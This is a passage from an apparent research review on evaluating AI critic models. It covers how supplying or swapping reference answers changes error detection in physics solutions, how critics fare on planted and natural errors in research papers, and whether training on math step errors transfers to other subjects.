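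| Qwen3-32B | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
| Fable 5 | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 94.5% of all solutions. It would rank first if the test counted only the errors caught, but it was barely better than a coin toss at telling flawed solutions from sound ones. Kimi K3 had the opposite fault, rarely objecting to sound solutions but missing most of the flawed ones. Fable 5 caught almost three-quarters of the flawed solutions and objected to only about 4% of the sound ones. (Kimi K3 ran with little reasoning to save money, so its score may understate its ability.)

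### What the answer adds

The team then gave the critics the reference answer, described it as known to be correct, and warned that a solution with the right answer could still contain a false step. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. When the prompt described the same answer as unverified, balanced accuracy was 0.712.

Almost all of the extra errors the critics caught were in solutions with wrong answers. The table shows approximate averages for the eight critics, calculated from the study's figures.

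| Type of solution | Number | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 83 | 65% | 95% |
| Right answer, with an error | 24 | 52% | 44% |
| Right answer, no error | 130 | 35% | 24% |

A right answer made critics more willing to pass a solution, whether or not its reasoning was sound. This reduced false objections but did not help critics find errors in solutions with right answers. Their success rate on those errors fell from 52% to 44%, which could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −20 to +3 percentage points. For all eight critics, the gain on wrong-answer solutions was larger than the change on right-answer solutions that contained an error.

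Giving critics the answer also hid differences in their skill. Without the answer, Qwen3-32B was close to guessing, but with it, the model flagged 96% of the solutions with wrong answers, almost the same as Fable 5's 99%.

A rule that flags a solution only if its final answer is wrong would score 0.888 on this test, well above the critics' average. It would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and raise no false objections, but it would miss every flawed solution with a correct final answer and could not locate the error in any solution.

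When critics were given the known answer, their score for locating the first wrong step exactly rose only from 0.261 to 0.379. The share of errors they missed fell from 38% to 17%, but the share of flawed solutions in which they named a step after the first wrong one rose from 21% to 35%. This pattern would be expected if critics worked backward from a wrong conclusion, although the study doesn't establish that they did.

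Some of the gain in localization was real. Critics that flag more solutions will name the right step more often by luck, but localization still improved after Yeadon and colleagues corrected for this. It also improved, from 0.382 to 0.632, on the 19 solutions where the physicists and the models all chose the step given in the final label.

### Swapping the answer

These comparisons involve different solutions, and errors may simply be harder to find in solutions that reach the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments that kept each solution the same and changed only the answer presented as correct. They used all the critics except Kimi K3.

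In the first experiment, the critics read 82 solutions with wrong answers. When the team replaced the true reference answer with the solution's own wrong answer, the share of solutions the critics flagged fell by 65.9 percentage points. This left the share 38.9 points below its level when the critics saw no reference answer.

Critics even dropped correct objections. In 177 cases, a critic had named the exact first error when shown no answer. It passed the solution in 98 of these cases when given the matching false answer, but in only two when given the true answer.

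The second experiment used 50 sound solutions. The team presented another model's wrong answer to the same question as the correct one, so the solutions appeared wrong. Critics flagged errors 58.0 percentage points more often than when they were given the true answer. Of the 199 new objections, 165 (82.9%) named a step inside the argument instead of the conclusion. If the labels are right, the critics were finding fault with correct steps to explain a conflict created by the false answer. The prompt may have encouraged this, because critics were asked for the number of the first wrong step and had no clear way to report an error they couldn't locate.

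False answers misled stronger critics too. When shown a false answer that matched the solution's, Fable 5 flagged 19% of the wrong-answer solutions, down from 83% when shown no answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 27%, down from 84%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed least because it flagged most solutions whatever answer it saw.

### When trusting the answer is reasonable

A critic that relies on the reference answer can reasonably treat a solution that matches it as less likely to contain an error. In this study, 45% of all solutions contained an error, but only 16% of those with right answers did.

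Suppose a critic puts the probability that a solution contains an error at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, before it is given the information that the final answer is right. All of the sound solutions had right answers, but only 24 of the 107 flawed ones did, so the odds should fall to 4 × 24/107, or about 0.9 to 1. That is a probability of about 47%, which makes passing the solution a defensible choice. This calculation assumes that the critic's evidence about the steps is independent of the answer. If the critic has found a plain arithmetic mistake, a right answer should hardly change its estimate.

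Yeadon and colleagues make the same general point. They are concerned that a test that supplies the answer measures two skills at once, checking the argument and comparing conclusions. They do not call the critics irrational for relying on an answer that the prompt described as correct. Wrong reference answers also occur outside such experiments, and the team found some in Humanity's Last Exam itself.

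Critics sometimes reject an answer supplied in the prompt. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade short factual answers strictly against a reference, sometimes a deliberately false one. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% with true references to 49.8% when the team swapped in unrelated answers. It often rejected answers that matched the false reference, apparently because the reference conflicted with its own knowledge. GPT-5 mostly followed the instruction, and its accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A critic may therefore rely more on a supplied answer when it has no confident answer of its own, as is likely on very hard physics questions.

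The correct answer also doesn't always help. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tested four models on PRMBench with and without it. The answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, and each model's overall accuracy at finding the first error changed by only about one percentage point. The models could probably solve many of the problems themselves, so the answer may have added little information.

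### How serious the hidden errors were

The evidence about errors behind right answers comes from only 24 solutions, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of them. Most of the errors were minor:

- Eight were in attempts that the solver abandoned or mistakes that it repaired.
- Seven were in side claims that the answer did not need.
- Seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not change the result.
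- Two undermined the argument for the answer.

One of the two serious errors was in a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The solver answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The answer was still right, because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency. In the other case, the solver had to count how many values in a set were below 14. It wrongly argued that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right.

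Under the study's strict rule, a critic misses an error if it passes a solution with a slip that is later repaired, but many users would not mind. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often critics miss serious flaws in solutions with right answers. The swapped-answer experiments are stronger evidence about the effect of the answer, because they don't depend on these 24 solutions.

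### Critics that work out the answer themselves

A critic that isn't given the answer can still solve the problem and compare the results. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this on grade-school and competition problems that current models solve easily. They planted flaws in correct solutions but kept the right answers, either by removing a premise from the problem, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or replacing the reasoning with a circular argument. Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3 without a reference answer, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

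Each of the nine models marked down at least 97% of the solutions with wrong answers. When the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, o1 detected the flaw 25.2% of the time, GPT-5 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83.4%. The models' written reasoning showed that they often solved the problem first and then accepted the solution because its answer matched theirs.

The researchers also took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to each final answer. The reasoning stayed the same, but the models now rejected between 51% and 87% of the solutions.

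In the same study, 195 people noticed 74.5% of the flaws, more than most of the models did. But the people saw only problems from the grade-school set, on which the models also did better than on other problems.

Some of the labels are debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution gives the correct answer, 20 trucks, and cites invented principles such as "Quantifiable Equilibrium", but it also explains that 20 and its double add up to 60. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks because this explanation amounts to the equation t + 2t = 60. Sun and colleagues count this as a missed flaw because the solution asserts the answer without deriving it, but a human teacher might also give it full marks.

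A more specific task can help critics look past a right answer. Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check solutions that had reached the right answer. They gave it the answer, described the six types of fault, and asked it to explain how any faulty reasoning had still led to the right result. It flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that annotators had found unsound, but also 93 of the 555 they had found sound. The solutions came from small models, whose errors may be easier to spot than those of the strongest models. Mang and colleagues didn't test a plainer prompt, so it's unclear how much the instructions helped.

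### What a fair test withholds and reports

A test of how well critics check reasoning should include a condition without the reference answer, as Yeadon and colleagues recommend. To also measure how useful the answer is, a developer can reveal it after the critic has committed to a verdict without it. This order produced the best exact localization in the Yeadon study, 0.418, and it keeps a record of what the critic could find unaided.

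Evaluations of critics should report results separately for solutions with a wrong answer, solutions with a right answer but an error in the steps, and sound solutions. They should also report how accurately critics locate the first wrong step, and how a rule that checks only the final answer would score. On ProcessBench, that rule would detect 1,700 of the 2,221 flawed solutions and pass every sound one, for a balanced accuracy of about 88%. Its score on the benchmark's official F1 metric would be 0, because it never identifies a wrong step.

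When a test gives the critic an answer, swapping that answer while keeping the steps the same is an easy further check. If the critic's verdict changes, it depends partly on the answer. Yeadon and colleagues had access to the answers when they prepared their labels, and they warn that this could have led them to miss subtle errors in solutions with right answers. ProcessBench's annotators also had reference solutions, so its labels may have the same problem.

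A fair test also needs enough solutions that reach the right answer despite an error. If a critic catches the error in half of 24 such solutions, its measured catch rate has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Reducing this to 10 points would take about 96 solutions. At the rate in the physics study, researchers would have to label about 600 right-answer solutions to find that many with errors of any kind, and several thousand to find that many with serious ones. Selecting questions that tend to produce right answers with unsound reasoning, as Mang and colleagues did, would take much less labeling, but the results would not show how common such errors are.

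## How critics do on errors in research papers

An expert can usually settle whether an objection to a mathematical solution is right, because each step is either right or wrong, and a reader can check it against the problem and the earlier steps using only the text and standard mathematics. If a solution contains errors, one comes first, so a label can be a single step number. A paper that reports an experiment may lack all of these features, depending on what is wrong with it.

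### One study with three faults

Suppose 40 students who sleep badly, all at one university, take a timed memory test, wear an eye mask at night for four weeks, and take the test again. There is no comparison group that takes the test twice without wearing masks in between. The students' average time falls from 50 seconds to 46. The authors define the change as the time after minus the time before, and report it as +4 seconds. They conclude that eye masks improve memory in adults.

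The study has a sign error, since 46 − 50 is −4. It also lacks a control group, and people often do better on a test the second time, so practice alone may explain the improvement. The conclusion is too broad, because only students with poor sleep took part.

| Question | Sign error | Missing control | Overstated conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a reader check it from the earlier text? | Yes, from the definition and the two averages | Partly: the text shows that there was one group, but not that a second was needed | Partly: the text shows who took part, but not whether other adults would respond differently |
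| Does the check need outside facts? | No | Yes: how much practice speeds people up on this test | Yes: how these students differ from other adults |
| Does it have one earliest place? | Yes, the reported change | No: it could belong to the methods, the result or the conclusion | Not a useful one: the claim probably appears in the abstract, before any evidence |
| Is it simply right or wrong? | Wrong | A matter of degree | A matter of degree |

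The missing control would matter less if earlier studies had found no practice effect on this test. The conclusion becomes safer as the authors narrow it from "adults" to "young adults" to "students who sleep badly", but reviewers could disagree about when it becomes acceptable. Even finding a numerical error can require evidence from outside the paper. If the authors had miscopied an average from their data, the result could be wrong even though the subtraction was correct.

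Errors in mathematics can also be hard to judge, because proofs may depend on cited papers and unstated conventions, and experts disagree about how much detail a proof needs. But the sign error is much easier to mark than the other two faults, and researchers who test critics on papers have mostly chosen errors like it.

### Planted errors of four types

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They deliberately left out missing controls and the adequacy of experiments, which are hard to quantify and usually have no clear right answer. Each paper had one clean copy and three altered ones, and nearly every altered copy contained one error of each of these types:

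- **Mathematics:** for example, a flipped sign in an equation.
- **Numbers:** one paper reported a 200-fold speedup, from 13 hours to 4 minutes, and the altered copy said 6 minutes.
- **Citations:** one altered copy changed a percentage taken from another paper from 14.3 to 16.5.
- **General issues:** these ranged from typos to a conclusion that went far beyond the systems studied.

A language model wrote the errors. Three models, one of which had also written the astrophysics errors, then judged whether each review had caught each error, usually by majority vote. On one paper, a human annotator agreed with their verdicts in 127 of 132 cases.

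The table shows the share of errors that four critics caught. The first three are single models given a "structured" prompt containing almost 6,000 words of instructions on what to check. The fourth, Skepthical, is the team's own system, which combines several models with programs that recompute equations and numbers. It also downloads cited papers to check their contents.

| Critic | Field | Mathematics | Numbers | General issues | Citations |
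|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 75.6% | 79.5% | 72.7% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Machine learning | 91.1% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Astrophysics | 55.0% | 79.1% | 58.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Machine learning | 77.8% | 84.4% | 68.9% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Astrophysics | 45.2% | 57.8% | 35.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Machine learning | 62.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 26.7% |
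| Skepthical | Astrophysics | 73.8% | 80.0% | 82.2% | 46.7% |
| Skepthical | Machine learning | 77.8% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 53.3% |

Each percentage rests on about 45 errors, so most have a margin of around 10 to 15 points either way.

A critic needs facts from outside the paper to catch citation errors. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught almost half of these errors, and none of the other 11 systems in the study caught more than 27%. One of those systems, the coding agent Claude Code, could have downloaded the cited papers but never did.

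Single models did much better on citations in machine learning. This was partly because a reader who knows the field could reject more of the errors there from memory, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper. Zubeldia and colleagues estimate that this difference explains about a quarter of the improvement. The rest probably came from the models' greater familiarity with the machine learning literature.

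The scores for general issues are harder to interpret because that category mixed serious faults with typos and other cosmetic slips, which the researchers labeled "subtle". In machine learning, the capable systems caught an average of 71% of the "subtle" general errors, 45% of the "clear" ones and 81% of the "blatant" ones. The "clear" errors included methods that did not match the results and references to evidence missing from the paper. Such errors resemble the faults of a badly reported experiment more than typos do, and critics missed more than half of them in both fields.

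The prompt also made a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 45.2% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics papers with the structured prompt, but only 2.4% with a one-sentence request for a referee report. A critic can therefore miss errors it is able to find if the prompt doesn't ask it to check the equations.

### False objections to equations

Zubeldia and colleagues also had every system review the clean copies, and then judged whether its objections were valid. For most systems, they judged fewer than 10% of the objections clearly false. But mathematical objections were much less reliable than the others. Pooled over the systems built on leading models, 30% of the mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% of those in machine learning were judged false, compared with 3% of objections about general issues.

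These figures are consistent with the high detection rates, because the share of a critic's objections that are false depends on how many real errors the papers contain. The clean papers may have had few wrong equations, but almost any paper has some unclear description or unsupported remark that a critic can rightly point out.

The rates for mathematical objections are also uncertain because the numbers are small. The machine learning papers had a median of five displayed equations. With the structured prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 69 objections of all types on the 15 clean machine learning papers, nine of which were false. A few different verdicts could have changed the mathematical rate considerably.

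The two kinds of objection also had different judges. Three language models with access to the paper assessed the general ones. Their votes often differed, with correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.6. An objection they rated ambiguous did not count as false, which favors vague criticism. It is hard to prove that a paper did not need more discussion of its limitations, but a program can refute a claim that two expressions are unequal.

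Skepthical's own mathematics module, which uses computer algebra, judged the mathematical objections. Zubeldia and colleagues found that the module's section of Skepthical's reviews identified only seven of the 31 planted mathematical errors in astrophysics that the full reviews caught. The module may do better when an objection specifies where to look. But if it fails to recognize some valid objections, the rates of 30% and 67% are too high. The researchers did not have a person check its verdicts.

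More thorough checking again brought more false objections. With a 471-word prompt that only named the four types of error, GPT-5.5 detected 90.5% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics, compared with 75.6% under the much longer prompt. But the share of its objections that were false rose from 3.4% to 17.1%. Across the models, most of the additional false objections were mathematical.

### An audit of published AI papers

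In an earlier audit, people checked the objections and found many more of them valid. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a critic from GPT-5 for *To Err Is Human* and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers. One call to the model listed objective mistakes, and another tried to remove the false objections. The researchers told the model in both calls to ignore experimental design.

The team then checked all 316 objections to 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. In the full set of papers, 54% of the objections were mathematical. If the same share held for the 316, about 171 of them were mathematical. Even if all 53 false objections were among those, only about 31% of the mathematical objections would be false. That is less than half the rate Zubeldia and colleagues found in machine learning.

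The difference could have several causes. Bianchi and colleagues checked only papers in which the critic had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, so these papers probably contained more real errors than usual. They also counted minor typos in formulas as mistakes. They were judging their own system, although they read the papers to do so. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, they considered 86 serious enough to affect the results or mislead a reader.

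The team planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of its own papers, and the critic caught 60% of them on average: 66.7% of those in mathematics, 61.9% in tables and figures, 55.9% in the text and 53.8% in cross-references. The advantage in mathematics is modest and, with so few planted errors, could be due to chance.

Some of the false objections came from problems that a critic of typed solutions rarely faces. In one case, the software that extracted the text had dropped a square root, so a correct rate of 1/√n looked like an incorrect 1/n. In another, the critic rejected a properly defined symbol, apparently because other papers use that letter for something else. Outside knowledge also helped the critic. Without web access, it noticed that a dataset described as having 30 million pairs had about 0.3 million.

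The critic reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the 2,500 papers, so a verdict that a paper "contains an error" is almost useless unless the reader also knows what the error is and how much it matters. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three open models on articles from eight journals. All three reported "clear errors" in most of the articles, and one reported them in almost every article. The answer depended much more on the model than on the journal.

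### Errors that authors admitted

A critic's real task is to find accidental errors, although planted ones are convenient. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 91 accidental errors from 83 papers in a test called SPOT. The papers' authors had acknowledged every error, and 32 of the errors led to retractions. The test excludes any error that a reader could find only with outside material, such as the original data or an image in another paper.

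| Type of error | Number in SPOT |
|---|---|
| Equation or proof | 37 |
| Duplicated or manipulated figure | 27 |
| Conflicting data in text, tables or figures | 18 |
| Statistical reporting | 4 |
| Wrong or mislabeled material | 3 |
| Experimental setup, including missing controls | 2 |

The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors on average, and only 6.1% of its objections matched a listed error. Its results depended heavily on the type of error. Given four attempts, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and almost none of the errors in equations.

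The 6.1% is the share of o3's objections that matched a listed error, and it probably understates how many were right. Son and colleagues counted all the others as false, and SPOT lists only about 1.1 errors per paper. Bianchi and colleagues confirmed about 4.4 mistakes per paper in their sample, most of them minor. If the SPOT papers had as many, a perfect critic that reported them all would score only 25%. Son and colleagues, however, considered unlisted errors very unlikely after experts had examined some of the objections in detail.

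Newer systems have done much better on the mathematical part of SPOT. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them in a single pass. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 26.

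The detection rates of 21.1% and 89.7% are not directly comparable, because the 21.1% covers all types of error, including those in figures, and the newer test also accepted different descriptions of the same mistake. The result for o3 on equations is a fairer comparison, although that test allowed four attempts and used a stricter grader. Jayaram and colleagues do not report how many false objections their tool raised on these papers.

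Google offered an earlier version of the tool to authors before they submitted papers to two computer science conferences, and 857 of them answered a survey. More than 90% found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 55.8% at the theory conference and 64.8% at the machine learning conference said it was mostly or entirely factual. False claims that a proof was wrong were among the most common problems. Of the machine learning respondents, 31% ran new experiments because of the review. This suggests that the tool could point out missing evidence, though the survey does not show whether the experiments changed any conclusions.

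### Faulty reasoning and missing information

Critics have more trouble when an error affects a paper's argument but leaves its equations and numbers intact. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used two models to extract the main claims of machine learning papers and alter the text so that a claim no longer held. The altered passage had to remain consistent with its surroundings. The test contains 713 errors. GPT-5, the best of five critics, included the error among its top ten suspect passages in 39.1% of cases and ranked it first in only 9.0%.

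These scores are low partly because the researchers discarded an error if the model that planted it could find it again when asked. Only about 7% of the errors that GPT-5 wrote passed this and the other filters before the team compiled the papers. The test can still rank critics, but its percentages do not show how often critics would miss such errors in an ordinary set of papers.

Xi and colleagues also had to accept more than one location for an error. If a planted change to an algorithm's description makes a later statement about the algorithm's speed wrong, a critic could reasonably object to either passage. They therefore had a model list every passage the error affected, and gave critics credit for naming any of them.

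Better ways of reading a long paper seem to help most with faulty reasoning. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted mathematical errors, false claims, faulty reasoning and experimental design errors in papers from eight fields. They compared a single prompt with OpenAIReview, an open-source system that reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions, assumptions and claims. OpenAIReview detected 68.4% of the faulty reasoning, compared with 36.8% for the single prompt, but its gain on altered equations was smaller. A reader can often catch a wrong equation from the nearby text, but may need to remember an assumption from ten pages earlier to catch a faulty inference.

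The best version, which used GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the planted errors, and six models together caught 83.3%. Online users of OpenAIReview liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them. Most complaints were about false objections and trivial points.

Critics find it harder still to notice information missing from a paper. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was too easy for current models, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text. For example, he deleted one paper's explanation of how its main measure was calculated. GPT-5.5, the best of the 11 systems, caught 71 errors. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

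In one of these seven cases, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration (recording the plans for a study before running it) and about having reported every measure and exclusion. Without such statements, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the successful ones. No critic asked about this. As with the missing control in the eye mask study, every remaining sentence may be true. A critic that reads only the paper also cannot tell whether the authors failed to do something or only failed to mention it.

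Litvak could not measure how many objections were false. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for each planted error it caught. Many of the other comments may have been valid, since the original papers had their own weaknesses, which nobody had listed. Experts would have to judge every comment to find out.

*Tampered ML* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty when it tests judgments of experimental design. It gives a model two proposals for the same experiment, the original and a version with a planted flaw, and asks which is better, so nobody has to decide whether a design is good enough in absolute terms. But a reviewer of a finished paper has no second version to compare it with.

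### Claims that go beyond the study

The errors that remain after careful checking may differ from those that researchers plant. *SCIENTIST CREW* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) presents a system of 30 AI agents that writes a paper from a study's code and results. A program recomputes every number in the text. One agent compares each citation with the cited paper's abstract, and another, the claim auditor, compares each claim with a "ledger" of what the data support.

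Two people then checked five finished papers by hand, two from this system and three that a single AI agent had written.

| What the people checked | Items | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 618 | 1 |
| Sentences with citations | 82 | 1 |
| Claims | 179 | 5 |
| References | 78 | 0 |

All five faulty claims went beyond what the study had shown. One paper stated that label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data, lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one, logistic regression. Another stated that a score "does not improve", although it did improve in one setting in the paper's own table.

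The single agent's papers also had only one wrong number, so the recomputation does not explain why such errors were rare. They were probably rare partly because the studies were mostly small and their results were easy to look up. Five papers are too few to estimate how common any error is in AI-written research.

The claim auditor had approved the sentence about linear classifiers after matching it to a ledger entry about logistic regression. The data supported that entry, so the auditor accepted the sentence's broader wording. When the same auditor read the paper without the ledger, it flagged the sentence. Critics of mathematics can make a similar mistake when they have a reference answer, by checking for a match instead of reading the argument.

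Nguyen and Bagci therefore had the auditor list what each study had not tested, such as other linear classifiers. The table compares the two versions on the five papers, leaving out one claim on which the two people disagreed.

| Auditor | Overstated claims caught | Acceptable claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 of 5 | 24 of 173 |
| With a list of what was not tested | 4 of 5 | 21 of 173 |

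The researchers wrote the new rules after seeing which claims the people had marked, so the improvement may not hold for other papers. The auditor also objected mostly to claims that the people accepted. Only three of the original version's 27 objections were right, and only four of the new version's 25.

The same kind of auditor had looked nearly perfect on planted errors. Nguyen and Bagci rewrote six claims in one paper so that they went beyond the evidence, and ran the original auditor three times. It caught all six every time and flagged only two untouched claims across the three runs. But the planted claims were much bolder than the natural ones. In one, they changed "not significant at 20% noise" to "significant at every noise rate". In another, they wrote that the method outperformed its competitors, which the study had never tested. By contrast, "linear classifiers" is only slightly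 broader than "logistic regression", and many readers would take it as a fair summary.

The system's AI reviewers also criticized one of its studies for lacking controls and using only two small datasets. Nguyen and Bagci treated these as real weaknesses that rewriting could not fix. So critics can object to missing controls, but nobody has measured how often they do so when a control is needed, or how often they ask for one that is unnecessary.

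### What planted errors can show about natural ones

When researchers plant errors in a paper, they know which errors a critic should find. They can test different critics on the same errors, or change only the prompt, and compare how many errors each critic or prompt catches. Testing critics on copies without planted errors also helps measure false objections, provided someone judges each objection. But a catch rate for planted errors applies to natural ones only if the two are similar in kind, difficulty and frequency.

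The mix of error types alone can greatly change the share of errors a critic catches. GPT-5.5 with the structured prompt caught 61.3% of the planted errors in astrophysics, where the four types were about equally common. Nobody knows the true mix of natural errors, but if 70% were wrong citations and the other three types made up 10% each, the same critic would catch only about 36%.

Litvak suggests estimating it from the critics' own findings:

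estimated number of errors = number found / share of planted errors caught

If critics find 12 errors of one type in a set of papers, and they catch 10% of planted errors of that type, the papers probably contain about 120. Litvak points out that this method fails for types of error that no critic catches, because the catch rate is zero and the estimate would require dividing by it. The method also assumes that every error found is real and that critics catch natural errors as often as planted ones.

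That last assumption is doubtful because a planted error often conflicts with the rest of the paper. In one of the astrophysics papers, the altered abstract mentioned 140 dwarf galaxies while the main text still had 14. A critic could catch the mismatch without knowing anything about galaxies. An author who had miscounted would probably have used the wrong number throughout. Chi and Wang dealt with this problem in formal logic by recomputing every step after the planted error, but a program cannot recompute the rest of an empirical paper. Xi and colleagues let their models alter several passages to keep the text consistent.

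Some planted errors are too minor to be worth raising in a review. For *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a report on AI reviews at a large conference, two people inspected 35 changes that a model had made to published papers. They agreed that 22 were real scientific errors that a reviewer should raise, and that nine were too minor to mention. A critic would have lost credit for rightly ignoring those nine. Human checkers accepted a larger share of the errors planted by Xi and colleagues, 110 of 118.

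Researchers can also check that each type of planted error occurs in practice. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) had annotators distort correct citations, and found at least one published example of every type of distortion. This doesn't show how common each type is.

Collections of natural errors can mislead in a different way, because they include only errors that someone noticed. SPOT also required each paper's authors to admit the mistake, and authors are more likely to admit a wrong equation or a duplicated image than a questionable design. Only two of its 91 errors concern the experimental setup, but that does not mean such faults are rare. To estimate how common they are, experts would have to read a random sample of papers closely and record every fault, including those no critic had reported.

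## Whether training on located errors carries over to other subjects

Finding every fault in a random sample of papers would take experts a great deal of time, while mathematics already has hundreds of thousands of step labels. If the skill carried over, training on mathematics would be a cheap way to build critics of research papers. People who say that it does carry over may mean any of three things:

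- Models that criticize mathematics well also criticize other work well.
- Training a model on located mathematical errors makes it a better critic of other work.
- This training makes it a better critic of empirical research claims in particular.

A strong model may be a good critic in other subjects even if training on mathematical errors didn't help it there. To show that the training carries over, researchers have to compare the model's critiques of work in another subject before and after training.

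Even the correlation between critics' scores in different subjects is loose. GPT-4o scored 61.9 on ProcessBench but found the first error only 16.0% of the time on 100 of Chi and Wang's synthetic logic chains. Picking one of the seven to ten steps at random would succeed about 12% of the time. GPT-5 reached 57.5% and Gemini 3.1 reached 82.5%. Labeling differences may explain part of GPT-4o's drop, because Chi and Wang count skipped lines and needless repetition as errors, and the experts who labeled ProcessBench might not have marked some of these as errors.

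### From logic to mathematics

Logic and mathematics are closely related, since in both each step must follow from the steps before it. Chi and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on logic chains with an error planted at a known step, then tested it on ProcessBench. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Logic examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
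| None | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 5,000 | 18.0 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 21.2 | 21.3 | 18.6 | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The untrained model did worse than random guessing, which scores about 11 on eight-step solutions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to use both verdicts and to name a step in the required form, which the model could learn from the logic examples even if their error labels were wrong. The final average of 19.2 is above the guessing level, so the model probably learned something about errors too. That average is far below the 56.5 of the Qwen team's PRM trained on human labels, although that PRM started from a different model. Chi and Wang call the signal weak and tested this transfer on only one base model.

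The same study also has some evidence about transfer in the opposite direction, from mathematics to logic. On seven tests of logical reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight answers to each question, and various models then picked one. Qwen2.5-7B's own picks were right 56.7% of the time on average. Two published versions of the model adapted to mathematics reached 61.0% and 60.1%, close to the 61.5% of a PRM trained on the logic errors. The gains were uneven across tests. One of the mathematical versions raised accuracy from 54.3% to 66.7% on a test called "tracking" but lowered it from 54.3% to 51.2% on FOLIO, a test of deductions in first-order logic. Since these versions were adapted to mathematics in general, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from training on located errors.

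### From mathematics to science questions and code

Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM only on checks of mathematical solutions, then used it to choose among candidate answers to 86 doctoral-level physics questions and 200 programming problems. It outperformed a classifier built from the same base model and trained on all of PRM800K by 8% in physics and 4.5% in programming. If these are percentage points, the margins are about seven physics questions and nine programming problems. The classifier's accuracy in physics fell sharply when it chose among 32 candidates.

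The critic that writes out its reasoning coped better with new subjects, but both critics were trained on mathematics, so the comparison doesn't show how much that training helped. Khalifa and colleagues say that ThinkPRM also beat their other baselines on both tasks, but part of that advantage may have little to do with finding errors. Training made most of their base models much more likely to reach a readable verdict, and a critic that reliably finishes its check will do better in any subject.

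*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematical PRMs on multiple-choice questions from 14 college subjects. A solver wrote 16 solutions to each question, and each solution's vote counted for the lowest score the PRM gave any of its steps. If nine solutions chose answer B with a lowest score of 0.3 each and seven chose answer C with 0.6 each, C would win by 4.2 to 2.7. The table shows how many percentage points this weighting added to the accuracy of an ordinary majority vote.

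| Subject | Majority vote | Gain with Math-Shepherd's PRM | Gain with the Qwen team's PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Biology | 75.38% | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Psychology | 61.60% | −0.13 | +0.67 |
| Law | 35.93% | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | −0.13 | +0.34 |

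Each subject has about 150 questions, so one question is worth about 0.67 points, and the gains in the last five rows are at most two questions. The PRMs helped in subjects that involve calculation and hardly at all in the others. The chemistry result of Lightman and colleagues fits this pattern.

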